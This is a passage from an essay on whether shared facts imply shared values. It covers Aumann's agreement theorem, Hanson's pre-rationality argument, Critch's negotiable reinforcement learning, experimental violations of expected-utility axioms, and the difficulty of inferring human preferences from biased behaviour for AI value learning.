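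Ben now says "1/3", which makes it public that the number isn't 4. If it were 3, Ann could work that out and her probability would fall to 0. Instead she says "1/2". Ben concludes that the number isn't 3 either, and his probability rises to 1/2. Neither can learn more from the other's opinion, so their opinions, which are now equal, are common knowledge. *Agreeing to agree* states the theorem the other way round, saying that people whose posteriors differ cannot have common knowledge of them.

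*Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004) explains the proof with an example. John and Mary both see a car speed away, and it becomes common knowledge that John estimates its age at X years and Mary at Y. John's detailed reasons vary across the possible situations in which this is common knowledge, but his estimate is X in all of them. If he knew only that he was in one of these situations, his estimate would be an average of Xs, which is X. By the same reasoning, Mary's would be Y. They would then have the same information, and they have the same prior, so X must equal Y.

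The result also holds under weaker assumptions. Cowen and Hanson report that John and Mary need not be certain that they are both honest or that they heard each other correctly. If each thinks there is only a small chance that either condition fails, their estimates can differ only a little. Agreement also need not take long. They cite a result by Scott Aaronson that two Bayesians who have exchanged about a thousand bits have less than a 10 per cent chance of still differing by more than 10 per cent.

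If Mary has taken full account of what John said, she shouldn't be able to predict whether his next estimate will be higher or lower than hers. But in practice people can usually predict this about the person they are arguing with, and laboratory experiments have found the same.

### Why the theorem leaves utilities alone

Aumann's premises are about probabilities and information, and his conclusion is about probabilities, so two agents can meet every condition and still want opposite things.

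The proof also shows why we can't simply replace "how old the car is" with "how good this would be". It relies on John and Mary estimating the same quantity. If John estimates how good something would be by his standards and Mary estimates it by hers, they are estimating different quantities, so their answers need not match.

But if they have the same utility function, there is only one quantity, and the theorem applies to it. Suppose that Ann and Ben both started with a probability of 10 per cent that prawns can suffer. Ann read a study whose results were about 2.1 times as likely if prawns can't suffer, which lowered her probability to 5 per cent. Ben read a separate study whose results were six times as likely if they can, which raised his to 40 per cent. When Ann says "5 per cent", Ben can work out how strong her evidence was without reading it, and she can do the same with his. Combining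 the two studies, both arrive at 24 per cent.

Ann and Ben needn't mention probabilities. For anyone with their utilities, the expected utility of eating prawns is 2 − 12*p*, where *p* is the probability of suffering. If Ann says that the dish is worth 1.4 to her and Ben says that it's worth −2.8 to him, each can work out the other's probability. After combining their evidence, both put *p* at 0.24 and value the dish at 2 − 12 × 0.24 = −0.88, so both order something else. They can reach agreement through what sound like statements of taste because they know that they have the same fact-dependent utility.

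The third diner, who assigns a utility of −1.25 instead of −10 to eating prawns that suffer, can follow this conversation and accept the figure of 24 per cent. His expected utility is then 0.76 × 2 − 0.24 × 1.25 = 1.22, so he eats the prawns. His choice is consistent with Aumann's theorem, which applies only to beliefs.

Carol and Dan, who have each checked part of a long list, are harder to fit into Aumann's model, because his agents would already know how many cases were harmful. Cowen and Hanson describe a result for "Bayesian wannabes", agents with limited computing power who want their estimates to be as close as possible to those they would have as perfect Bayesians. If such agents make a few simple calculations, they can agree to disagree about a fact only if they would also agree to disagree about something that is the same in every possible state of the world. The share of harmful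 cases in a fixed list is an example, since no private observation of the world bears on it. Carol should therefore pay attention to Dan's estimate for the same reason she would pay attention to a second attempt of her own.

### Hanson's argument about the origins of priors

Everything so far depends on a common prior, which Savage's axioms don't guarantee. In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, Hanson (2006) argues that people with different priors must also disagree about how those priors arose.

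In the usual models, everybody's prior is common knowledge, so no agent can wonder why it has the prior it has. Hanson adds an imaginary earlier stage, at which a "pre-agent" doesn't yet know which priors nature will hand out. The pre-agent's probabilities, its *pre-prior*, cover both ordinary events and the possible assignments of priors. Hanson then requires each agent's prior to be what its pre-prior would become on learning the assignment. If q_i is agent *i*'s pre-prior, p_1 to p_N are the priors that nature gives to the N agents, and E is any ordinary event, this *pre-rationality condition* is

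q_i(E | p_1, …, p_N) = p_i(E)

The left side depends on everyone's prior, but the right side depends only on *i*'s own. So once an agent takes its own prior into account, it must regard everyone else's as uninformative.

Hanson's example is two astronomers who have the same data but assign different probabilities, say 0.7 and 0.3, to the universe being infinite. By the condition, the first astronomer must hold that if nature had swapped their priors, the probability of an infinite universe would have been 0.3. If she thinks the two assignments were equally likely, she must believe that she was 7/3 times as likely to receive the higher prior in an infinite universe as in a finite one. Her colleague must believe the same about himself. Neither can accept that the size of the universe had no influence on who got which prior, because 0.7 would then have to equal 0.3.

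Ordinary explanations of why people differ don't support such beliefs. If optimism is partly genetic, then under Mendel's rules a brother and sister have the same chance of inheriting it, and neither is more likely to get the gene when optimism is warranted. Hanson says much the same about children who pick up their outlook from the adults around them. Some children may be better at extracting information from what they see, but Aumann's theorem already covers differences in information.

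We know about genes only because of things we have learned since birth, so Hanson allows the whole argument to be conditional on background information B:

q_i(E | p_1, …, p_N, B) = p_i(E | B)

Pre-priors may differ from person to person. People who agree closely enough about how their priors arose must nevertheless have the same priors.

### Can a bad start be corrected?

Wei Dai objects to Hanson's condition with the example of a robot, which Demski discusses in *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*. The programmer tosses a coin to decide whether the robot will expect other coins to land heads with probability 2/3 or 1/3. To meet the condition, the robot would need a pre-prior on which other coins tend to agree with the programmer's toss. But coins don't influence each other, so a pre-prior that reflects this can't satisfy the condition, even though the robot breaks no law of probability.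 Dai concludes that the condition assumes a rational process created you, which is often implausible. Hanson denies this and says the point is only to take into account how you were created.

Like Hanson, Demski thinks something is wrong with the robot, but he agrees with Dai that the condition doesn't show how to fix it. If cosmic rays occasionally altered a different robot's beliefs, its designers could program it to restore the old belief whenever it found evidence of a hit, with "a ray struck this memory cell" as the background information B. Dai's robot has no old belief to restore. Demski also doubts that a rule about pre-priors can bind an agent that has never had one and doesn't use one to make decisions. Hanson replied in the discussion that nobody should expect a complete recipe for becoming rational from any starting point, and that he had hoped only to add one more constraint.

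One reader asked why people should move towards each other even if their priors are arbitrary. If everyone rolled a die at birth for each proposition and took a tenth of the result as their prior, the average prior would be 0.35, and it isn't obvious why an average of meaningless numbers would be better than your own. Another reader answered that averaging removes random scatter but not shared error. If error is the squared difference between the probability and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false), using the average lowers the expected error by about 0.03, whatever the truth is. That gain is small, and conditioning on evidence would help more.

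According to the same discussion, Yudkowsky doesn't think you should give up a prior merely because some bias affected the process that produced it. Every chain of justification has to stop somewhere, and nobody's prior came from an entirely unbiased process. He also holds that other people's disbelief is weak evidence against you if you have a strong reason to think you know better. This is a good answer to someone who demands that you justify your prior from nothing, but it doesn't help an astronomer who admits that her prior and her colleague's came from the same random process and has no further reason to trust hers. Hanson's argument is persuasive in her case, although it doesn't establish which probability she should adopt instead.

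### Moral claims and honest disagreement

Cowen and Hanson apply the theory of disagreement to any dispute in which people agree on what the answer would be in each possible world and disagree only about which world is real. They include moral disputes if the people involved believe that moral questions have objectively correct answers. Suppose Carol thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that eating prawns is wrong, and another diner thinks there is a 40 per cent chance. If they mean the same thing by "wrong" and have a common prior, they cannot agree to disagree about this, just as they could not about the age of a car. The theorem does not apply to Carol and Erin, whose thresholds are 50 and 47, when 48 per cent of the cases are harmful, because they would describe the same world differently.

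Many philosophers think that basic moral truths hold in every possible world. If so, someone who is mistaken about them would not be right in any possible world. Mathematics raises the same problem, and Cowen and Hanson mention handling it by letting agents who don't know every logical truth give some probability to "impossible possible states". Carol could then treat a world in which the moral truth is different much as she would treat one in which the 87,653rd digit of π is different.

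Cowen and Hanson call a disagreement dishonest if it persists mainly because people break the standards of rationality to which they hold others. They think most disagreements are dishonest. People readily criticise others for holding self-flattering beliefs, but tend to assume, without much evidence, that they reason better than their opponents. In one survey they cite, 94 per cent of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. Bob and Sally would be making the same kind of assumption if each explained their dispute over abortion by claiming to weigh moral arguments better than the other.

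Yet the same paper lists differences "on values" among the honest disagreements that perfectly truth-seeking people might still have. The theory therefore applies to a moral dispute only if the dispute is about an objective answer rather than a difference in values. Cowen and Hanson don't offer a way to tell which kind of dispute Bob and Sally are having, though the charge of dishonesty depends on which kind it is.

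A footnote in the paper further weakens the boundary between beliefs and values. Since any prior can fit a person's choices if we rescale the utilities to match, one could argue that common priors are merely a convention for describing people. Suppose that Ben's 40 per cent was a prior and not the result of a study. We can describe him as having Ann's 5 per cent if we change his utilities for eating prawns from 2 and −10 to about 1.26 and −80. His expected utility is still −2.8. On this description he and Ann agree about prawns, as Aumann's theorem requires, but their values are now very different because we have moved the difference between them from their priors to their utilities.

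### Whether an upbringing can track the right values

Hanson's condition raises a similar question about values. Suppose I think suffering matters a great deal, you think it matters less, and we would have had each other's views if we had grown up in each other's homes. If the same reasoning applies as for the astronomers, I could keep my values only if I believed that my upbringing was better than yours at tracking something.

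Dai thinks that if the argument works for probabilities, it should work for utilities too. We would then reason as if a pre-agent had learned which utility function it was assigned. But an ideal agent's utility function doesn't change when it learns something, so the pre-agent would have to end up with the same utility function whichever one it was assigned. A person would therefore have the same values whatever genes or parents they had. Dai finds this absurd and takes it as a reason to doubt the condition. Hanson thinks values differ from beliefs because values are partly about the person who has them, whereas beliefs are about the world and so shouldn't change when only the believer changes.

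The question also came up in a discussion of *ambitious value learning*, the project of having an AI infer a utility function for humans that it could safely maximise. New circumstances change people, so an AI may learn values that people would no longer have in the future it brings about. One participant suggested that Hanson's argument might help with this problem. If human values were coherent and came from correct Bayesian reasoning, the values of people with common origins should converge, and new experiences shouldn't make them diverge. The participant admitted that this condition was a big assumption.

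Another participant replied that rationality does not constrain terminal values, or at least that it is reasonable to think so. On this view, which is roughly moral anti-realism, a person's terminal values can't be correct or incorrect. Evidence can correct instrumental values, but it can't show that someone ought to have valued something else for its own sake. The first participant then claimed, more modestly, that if people's terminal values come from a known distribution and experience changes them in ways we can understand, an observer should be able to learn what people value. That may be true, but it doesn't give people a reason to adopt the same values. Similarly, a linguist can predict which language a child will speak from where she grows up, but it doesn't follow that all children should speak the same one.

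Whether I must claim that my upbringing tracked some fact depends on the structure of the values it gave me. Suppose Ann grew up in a fishing village and Ben grew up with vegetarian parents. If their upbringings gave them different priors about whether prawns can suffer, Hanson's argument applies. To keep her prior, Ann would have to believe that she was more likely to be born in a fishing village if prawns feel nothing, which is implausible. The argument also applies if their upbringings gave them different hunches about the result of a calculation that defines both their utilities, or about a moral question that both think has a true answer.

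If the two homes instead gave them different utilities for the same fully described outcome, and neither of them thinks there is a correct figure, Ann doesn't need to claim that her upbringing was more reliable. She can simply say that it made her care about prawns and that a different one would not have. The reply in the discussion is right about values like this, but it goes too far if it is meant to cover everything people call a terminal value. Someone who insists that cruelty really is wrong, but thinks that people raised to deny it were just as likely to find the truth, is in the astronomer's position.

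Demski thinks it reasonable for two people to do something like averaging their beliefs if they find that only genetic chance made them differ, but not to average their values. In the prawn example, Ann assigns a utility of −10 to eating prawns that suffer, and the third diner assigns −1.25, so the average is about −5.6. If the probability that prawns suffer is 24 per cent, a person with the average utility has an expected utility of 0.17 from eating them and should order them. By Ann's own values, the expected utility is −0.88. People can expect averaging probabilities to bring them closer to the truth, but averaging utilities would have Ann agree to something she thinks is bad without making her more accurate.

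Demski adds that the line between beliefs and values is somewhat fuzzy. *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* reports that the two functions that represent a person's preferences can be mixed. If so, people who average what one description calls their beliefs may be averaging part of what another calls their values. Hanson's argument depends on a distinction between beliefs and values, but people's choices alone don't determine where it falls.

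### Economists who thought that tastes are the same

Some economists have argued that people's values already agree at a deeper level. John Harsanyi did so to compare how well off different people are. His argument uses *extended preferences*, which rank combinations of an outcome and the characteristics of the person who experiences it. For example, someone might prefer eating prawns as Ann, with her upbringing and tastes, to eating bean stew as Ben, with his.

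Harsanyi argued that everyone has fundamentally the same extended preferences, which rank combinations of an outcome *x* and *c*, all the causes that shape a person's preferences, such as genes and past experience. Because the same psychological laws govern everyone, he thought, a single function V(*x*, *c*) gives the utility of any outcome for any person. On this view, Ann and Ben want different things only because they have different values of *c*, so they should rank all combinations of *x* and *c* alike.

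John Broome replied that something can cause a preference without being an object of that preference. Everyone can accept the function V as a psychological prediction of what a person with a given history will want, and still want different things. If we ask Ann and Ben whether they would rather be Ann eating prawns or Ben eating stew, their upbringings will influence their answers, so Ann may prefer her life and Ben his. Including their upbringings in the options doesn't remove that influence. V also represents each person's preferences equally well if we change the zero and unit for one value of *c* and leave the others unchanged, so those preferences don't determine how Ann's dinner compares with Ben's.

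Hilary Greaves and Harvey Lederman argue that extended preferences make better sense than many critics have allowed. But they don't think the idea delivers the comparisons Harsanyi wanted, because people may have different extended preferences. They show that trying to combine these into a single ranking leads to a problem like the one in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which proves that no rule for combining people's rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions.

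In 1977, George Stigler and Gary Becker proposed that economists should treat tastes as stable over time and similar among people, and should explain differences in behaviour by differences in prices and incomes. On their account, people use goods, time and skill to produce the things they want, rather than wanting goods for their own sake. Someone who has listened to a lot of music gets more appreciation out of an hour at a concert than a beginner does, so she goes to more concerts. They attribute this to her greater skill at producing something everybody wants, rather than to an acquired taste for music.

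Stigler and Becker acknowledged that their thesis could not be directly proved, and defended it as a way to find explanations that economists would miss if they stopped at differences in taste. The method has merit, but it can't show that people agree about what matters, because an economist with enough freedom to choose what people are "producing" can give almost any two people the same utility function. Even if the function were the same, each person would be using it to rank their own music and comfort. The two sailors at the plank have the same tastes in this sense, and they fight because each wants to save himself.

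### Different beliefs and a shared machine

Harsanyi also proved a theorem about groups. Suppose two people have the same beliefs but different utility functions, and want to choose a plan for both. A plan is *Pareto optimal* if no other plan is better for one without being worse for the other. On Harsanyi's approach, they should give each utility function a fixed weight and maximise the weighted sum.

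Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, shows that fixed weights are no longer enough when the people also have different beliefs. His two parties, who might be a couple buying a household robot or two countries building a powerful AI, have to agree in advance on how a machine will act for both of them. If they choose a Pareto optimal policy, the machine must judge how well each action serves a party by using that party's own beliefs. As observations come in, it must also multiply each party's weight by the probability that the party gave to what the machine observed:

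new weight of party *i* ∝ *w_i* × P_i(observations)

Suppose two parties start with equal weights, and one gives an event a probability of 0.9 while the other gives it 0.3. If the event happens, the new weights are in the ratio 0.5 × 0.9 to 0.5 × 0.3, or 3 to 1. If it doesn't, the parties gave that outcome probabilities of 0.1 and 0.7, so the ratio is 1 to 7. When the parties have the same beliefs, the weights never change, and the result is Harsanyi's sum with fixed weights.

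Critch illustrates this with a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Beforehand, both prefer this second policy, which is in effect a bet on the colour. Critch proves that no machine with fixed weights can carry it out.

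Critch assumes that Alice's and Bob's probabilities are common knowledge. Aumann's theorem shows that perfect Bayesians with a common prior cannot have different probabilities if those probabilities are common knowledge. The weights therefore shift only when the parties have different priors or reason imperfectly. If Bob's confidence came from having seen the robot tested, Alice should learn from him before she bets. Critch lists such exchanges of information among the problems his result leaves open.

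Mathematically, the robot behaves like a single agent that is uncertain between two hypotheses: that Alice's beliefs and utility function are correct, or that Bob's are. We could therefore describe it as discovering whose values are right, but Critch calls the variable that links the two hypotheses a fiction. Neither Alice nor Bob believed that the colour of the cake affected who ought to have it. Critch still suggests that if people's minds work somewhat like the robot, a shift in their values might feel from the inside like "finding an answer" to a moral question.

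For the same reason, the result describes a bargain rather than an agreement about values. Alice gains influence by predicting a sensor reading, and would have gained just as much whatever her reason for wanting the cake. Evidence doesn't set the starting weights either. A policy that serves only Alice is also Pareto optimal, so the starting weights depend on what each party can get the other to accept. When the robot sees red, Bob no longer expects any cake, but his utility function hasn't changed.

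Desai, Critch and Russell observed the same thing in a simulation in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*. An agent moves over a grid on behalf of two parties who want it to reach different goals. The first party believes that every move succeeds, and the second believes that one move in five goes astray. The agent at first heads for the second party's goal. It turns towards the first party's goal after eight successful moves in a row, which the second party would have given a probability of only 0.8⁸, or about 17 per cent. Desai and colleagues estimated what the second party would then expect to receive, given its own beliefs, and found that it fell sharply. They tested this because a party in that position may be tempted to end the cooperation. The second party would not be tempted if the eight moves had persuaded it that the first party's goal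 was better.

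## How human decision-making departs from the model

Critch's parties have definite beliefs and values, and their robot only has to combine them. The inference from shared facts to different values assumes that ordinary people are much like those parties. Its third premise is that people approximate ideal Bayesian agents. Since the 1950s, economists and psychologists have tested this premise by looking for choices that no such agent would make.

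Occasional mistakes would do little harm to the premise. If a shopper misreads one price in twenty, her purchases over a year still show what she likes, because her errors point in different directions. Errors that all point the same way are more serious, because an observer who mistakes them for preferences will be wrong about her values however long he watches.

### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

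Suppose you can choose between a 28 in 36 chance of winning $10 and a 3 in 36 chance of winning $100. The average winnings are close, at $7.78 and $8.33. Most people choose the first gamble, but when they name a price for each, most put a higher price on the second. *Evaluation Scale or Output Format* credits Lichtenstein and Slovic with first demonstrating this *preference reversal*. *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk are Accompanied by Changes in Attention to Different Attributes* reports that the reversal rate can exceed 50 per cent for pairs of gambles designed to produce the effect.

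A person with such preferences can lose money and get nothing in return. Suppose she values the $10 gamble at $7 and the $100 gamble at $9, and will buy or sell at those prices. You sell her the $100 gamble for $9. She prefers the $10 gamble, so she swaps with you, and you then buy the $10 gamble from her for $7. She now has no gamble and is $2 poorer.

The same thing happens when people compare a small reward soon with a larger one later. In *Preference reversal in intertemporal decision making*, people chose the sooner reward 74 per cent of the time, but bid more for it than for the later one only 31 per cent of the time.

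These results count against stable utilities. If people had a fixed list of valuations, choosing and pricing would both draw on it and should rank the options in the same order. Perhaps such a list exists and one of the methods distorts it, but an observer couldn't tell from the answers alone which method to trust. The problem also arises in judgements that aren't about money. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* examines reversals in people's judgements of which treatment is more ethical.

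### The same outcomes in different words

In a problem by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease will probably kill 600 people unless the authorities act. One programme will save 200 people for certain. The other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people prefer the certain programme. The same two programmes can also be described by how many people will die. Under the first, 400 people will die. Under the second, there is a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that 600 will. Given this description, people tend to prefer the gamble.

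An ideal agent assigns utilities to outcomes, so rewording the same outcomes shouldn't change its choice. But "200 people will be saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400. A reader might take it to mean at least 200, and take "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. She would then have different beliefs about the two programmes and could reasonably choose differently. Earlier studies supported this explanation, because the effect of rewording usually disappeared when the descriptions were complete, but those studies were mostly small.

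DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, tested the defence on 1,697 US adults. Each person answered four problems, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire, and saw only one style of wording. The table shows the share of choices in which people took the gamble.

| Description | Worded as gains | Worded as losses |
|---|---|---|
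| Standard, with the certain option incomplete | 23.8% | 47.5% |
| Complete for both options | 25.0% | 34.9% |

Complete descriptions removed more than half of the effect, so the defence is partly right, but a gap of about 10 percentage points remains. If the groups were otherwise alike, the wording determined at least one in ten choices, even though people had complete descriptions of the options. The design can't show which people would have chosen differently under the other wording.

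DeKay attributes the remaining gap to how good or bad each phrase sounds to people. "400 people will not be saved" sounds milder than "no people will be saved", and a statistical model that allowed for this difference accounted for the gap. With selective descriptions, the share choosing the gamble ranged from 11 to 82 per cent. Values inferred from either extreme would mostly reflect the questionnaire's wording.

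### Allais's gambles

Savage's answers to Allais's problem in Paris violated independence, the axiom that lets an agent value each possible world separately. We can present the problem as a draw from a hundred numbered tickets, with prizes in millions of francs.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
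| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

People first choose between A and B, then between C and D. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so by independence they shouldn't matter. Without them, both questions are identical. Yet many people choose A and D. To prefer A, an expected-utility maximiser needs

0.11 × U(100) > 0.10 × U(500) + 0.01 × U(0)

and to prefer D it needs the reverse. No utility function for money satisfies both.

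Textbooks treat this pattern as well established, but *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, 2022) re-analyses 81 experiments from 29 studies and calls the pattern fragile. In one experiment, with imaginary prizes worth millions of dollars, 44 per cent of 236 people chose A and D, and 7 per cent made the opposite error, choosing B and C. When the same researcher presented the gambles in stages to another 212 people, the figures were 11 and 17 per cent. In a laboratory experiment with small real prizes, only 8 per cent of 74 students violated independence in either direction.

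This is encouraging for the model, but "fragile" describes only the particular pattern that Allais predicted. The results depend heavily on how the gambles divide the eleven tickets that matter. Allais gave ten to the large prize and one to nothing. When experiments split them about equally, people tend to make the opposite error. In one such experiment with 155 people, 56 per cent chose the equivalents of B and C, and only 41 per cent satisfied independence, fewer than the 50 per cent expected if they had all tossed coins. Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann found in *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (2022) that design matters in a similar way for another well-known violation, in which people switch to the riskier of two gambles when both chances of winning shrink by the same factor. So independence is a good approximation for some problems and a bad one for others, and experimenters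 can partly predict which.

### Do people regard their violations as mistakes?

Savage changed his answers when he saw that they were inconsistent. If most people would do the same, they might still be trying to be like the ideal agent, just as Dan is trying to get the correct count when he miscounts.

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first asked people which rules they wanted their decisions to follow, with money depending on the answers. Participants then chose between lotteries, saw where their choices broke a rule they had endorsed, and could change the choice, the rule, both or neither. They endorsed the standard axioms 85 per cent of the time and rules designed as their opposites only 10 per cent of the time. Many revised their choices to fit the axioms.

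Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reproduced these results from the original data and then looked at each of the six axioms separately. People reliably corrected their violations of two. One was transitivity, which forbids circular preferences, and the other says that adding an option nobody wants shouldn't change which of the others you choose. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the finding for this second axiom. The researchers found no evidence that people regard violations of independence as mistakes. They suggest that people may fail to recognise violations of the more complicated axioms, even when someone points them out.

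Another explanation is that people have reasons for these choices. Someone who chooses B and draws ticket 1 gets nothing after turning down a certain fortune, and would bitterly regret it. Someone who chooses D and gets nothing would probably have got nothing anyway. In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) used lotteries in which regret offers a reason to break an axiom, and let participants reconsider all their decisions. They classified a violation as a mistake if the person corrected it and then endorsed the axiom, and as intentional if the person kept it and rejected the axiom.

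Herweg and colleagues could classify almost half of their participants. Of these, 24 per cent never violated an axiom, 24 per cent made mistakes, and 52 per cent intentionally violated at least one axiom. The last figure does not show how common intentional violations are in daily life, because the lotteries were chosen to bring out such violations and the remaining participants could not be classified. The choice of lotteries may also explain why intentional violations of transitivity outnumbered mistakes in this experiment, whereas Bayle and colleagues found that people tend to correct violations of transitivity. But the experiment does show that some people keep a choice after comparing it with the axiom it violates, so the model describes neither how they choose nor how they want to choose.

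### When values affect what people believe

In the model, people also form their beliefs without regard to what they want to be true. *Human decision processes are not well factored*, an informal essay, argues that beliefs and values are entangled and that keeping them apart takes effort. In its main example, which is political, people's first instinct when evidence threatens their values is often to deny it or to examine it more harshly than evidence they welcome. In another, a man hears a colleague's objections to his plan for a new tool partly as an attack on something he is fond of, and he has to set that feeling aside before he can use what the colleague knows.

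The essay relies on common experience, not experiments, but an example shows how preferences can distort beliefs. Suppose Ann and Ben read ten studies of prawns. Five have results that are twice as likely if prawns can suffer, and five have results that are twice as likely if they can't. An impartial reader would end with the same probability she started with. Ann likes eating prawns, so she treats each unwelcome result as only about 1.4 times as likely if prawns can suffer. Her probability that they can falls from 5 per cent to 0.9 per cent. Ben has told all his friends that prawns suffer, and he discounts the results he dislikes by the same amount. His probability rises from 40 to 79 per cent. Their beliefs are now further apart, although they read the same studies, and more studies of this kind would widen the gap.

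Ann's and Ben's wishes have affected their probabilities, so their beliefs are no longer separate from their values. Each could still correct the other by pointing to the unequal standards. Because they have shared the evidence, the simple model would instead attribute their disagreement to different utilities.

However, scepticism towards opponents is not always a bias. A reader of the essay remarks that people get most of their information about distant matters from others, and that it is dangerous to accept it from people they are in conflict with. An ideal Bayesian agent would also discount a study if it thought the researchers would have reported the same result whatever they found. Ann is biased because she wouldn't apply this standard to researchers who told her that prawns feel nothing.

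### One behaviour, many sets of values

Since people depart from the model, an observer who wants to know their values has to work out two things at once: what they want, and how well they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the first a *reward function* and the second a *planner*. A planner *p* takes a reward function *R* and produces a *policy* π, a complete account of what the person does in every situation:

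p(R) = π

The observer sees only π, and many pairs of *p* and *R* produce it. Suppose Fay usually orders bean stew, but when she is tired she orders whatever the menu lists first. Her friends would say she prefers stew and gets careless late in the evening. Here are five descriptions of her, including theirs.

| Description | What she values | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| A careless person | Stew above prawns | Takes the dish she values more, unless tired |
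| A perfectly rational agent | Whatever she orders in each situation | Always takes what she values most |
| An anti-rational agent | Anything but what she orders in each situation | Always takes what she values least |
| A fixed rule | Nothing | Orders stew, or the first dish if tired |
| A careless anti-rational agent | Prawns above stew | Takes the dish she values less, unless tired |

All five order the same dinner every night. More observation wouldn't help, since Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. The problem is also worse than it is for rational agents. Their choices don't settle their probabilities and utilities, but do show which of two things they prefer in a given state. Without assuming that Fay is rational, we can't even tell from her choices whether she likes stew.

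Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any description of Fay has to generate her behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The fixed rule is that program with almost nothing added. The rational agent needs only one more line, which gives a reward of 1 to whatever the program does and 0 to everything else. The anti-rational agent adds a minus sign in two places. So these three are about as simple as any description can be. The fifth differs from the first only by the same two minus signs, so we can't use simplicity to determine whether she prefers stew or prawns.

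They prove this, provided the programming language can express such operations briefly. They also argue, without proving it, that the friends' description is more complex than the fixed rule, because it has to specify which of Fay's orders are mistakes and how bad each one is. They illustrate how much detail this takes with *anchoring*, in which an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay. In one experiment the number was the last digits of each person's social security number, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's biases would have to include many facts of this kind. It would also have to settle what counts as a bias, and people from different cultures can disagree about that, as can even the same person on different days.

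Fay's friends still agree about her, and they are probably right. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share *normative assumptions* about what others are likely to want and what counts as a reasonable way to pursue it, which they can't have learned from behaviour alone. The theorem concerns only behaviour, so it doesn't rule out replacing these assumptions with evidence from inside Fay's brain, where a process that compares dishes should look different from a fixed rule. But someone would still have to decide which process counts as valuing a dish and which as a disturbance.

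### Inferring values from a biased chooser

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) add such assumptions explicitly in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. Their program uses Bayes' theorem to infer which combinations of preferences, beliefs and biases best explain someone's actions. The main bias is *hyperbolic discounting*, which divides the value of something *d* days away by 1 + *kd*, where *k* measures impatience. If *k* is 1, $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 today, so the person prefers $100 today. But she prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because they are worth $3.44 and $3.23 today. On day 30, the $100 is available immediately, so she changes her mind and takes it.

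In the main example, someone sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. If he had wanted doughnuts all along, he could have gone to a nearer branch. The program infers that he prefers the café but didn't foresee the temptation, unless his actions are largely random. A second person takes a longer route to the café that avoids the shop. She may have foreseen the temptation, or she may have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed.

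In another case, someone ended up at the doughnut chain twice and at the café once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that he preferred the café, whereas a version without hyperbolic discounting inferred that he preferred doughnuts. When Evans and colleagues asked 120 people to explain the first two walks, temptation and avoiding temptation received the highest ratings.

The program works because its designers built in normative assumptions that we share. They treated a sudden desire for a doughnut as a bias and a plan made at a distance as an expression of what the person values. A different designer could have treated the plan as the error. The program's agreement with human judges shows that it reproduces human judgments, which is useful, but it is not independent evidence that those judgments are correct.

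If the assumptions about bias are wrong, the inferred values will be wrong too. Suppose Greta has a week to apply for a grant. The effort of applying has a utility of −1 for her, the benefit has a utility of 2.5 and comes a day later, and she discounts hyperbolically with *k* = 1. Applying today is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25 to her, and applying tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.5/3 = 0.33, so she puts it off. She makes the same comparison each day and keeps putting it off until the last day, when she can no longer wait and applies.

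An observer who assumes that Greta is rational and that delay has a small cost expects her to apply at once if the grant is worth more than the effort. After watching her wait for six days, he concludes that the grant is worth less than 1 to her. He is badly wrong about what she cares about, even though he recorded everything she did correctly. Allowing for random error would only make him less sure, because her delay is systematic.

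Accurate predictions don't guarantee a correct account of someone's values. A violinist who hates practising scales might practise them every evening for a year to pass an audition. An observer who thinks she loves scales will predict her behaviour correctly until the audition is over and she stops.

### Are preferences the right thing to look for?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to the search for a utility function behind human choices. Researchers who try to teach AI systems what people want commonly assume *Boltzmann rationality*, on which a person chooses option *c* with a probability proportional to

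exp(β × EU(*c*))

When β is 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person almost always takes the best option. The model therefore allows for mistakes, but not for the ones that experimenters find. A programme has the same expected utility however it is described, so a Boltzmann-rational person would take the gamble equally often in both of DeKay's versions.

One could add the known biases to the model one by one, but undiscovered biases would still distort the results. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer to explain biases as effects of limited time and brainpower, which would at least restrict the kinds of error an observer has to consider. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that this will be enough. They say we could treat human biases as the best use of limited resources in our ancestors' environment only if we assumed that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

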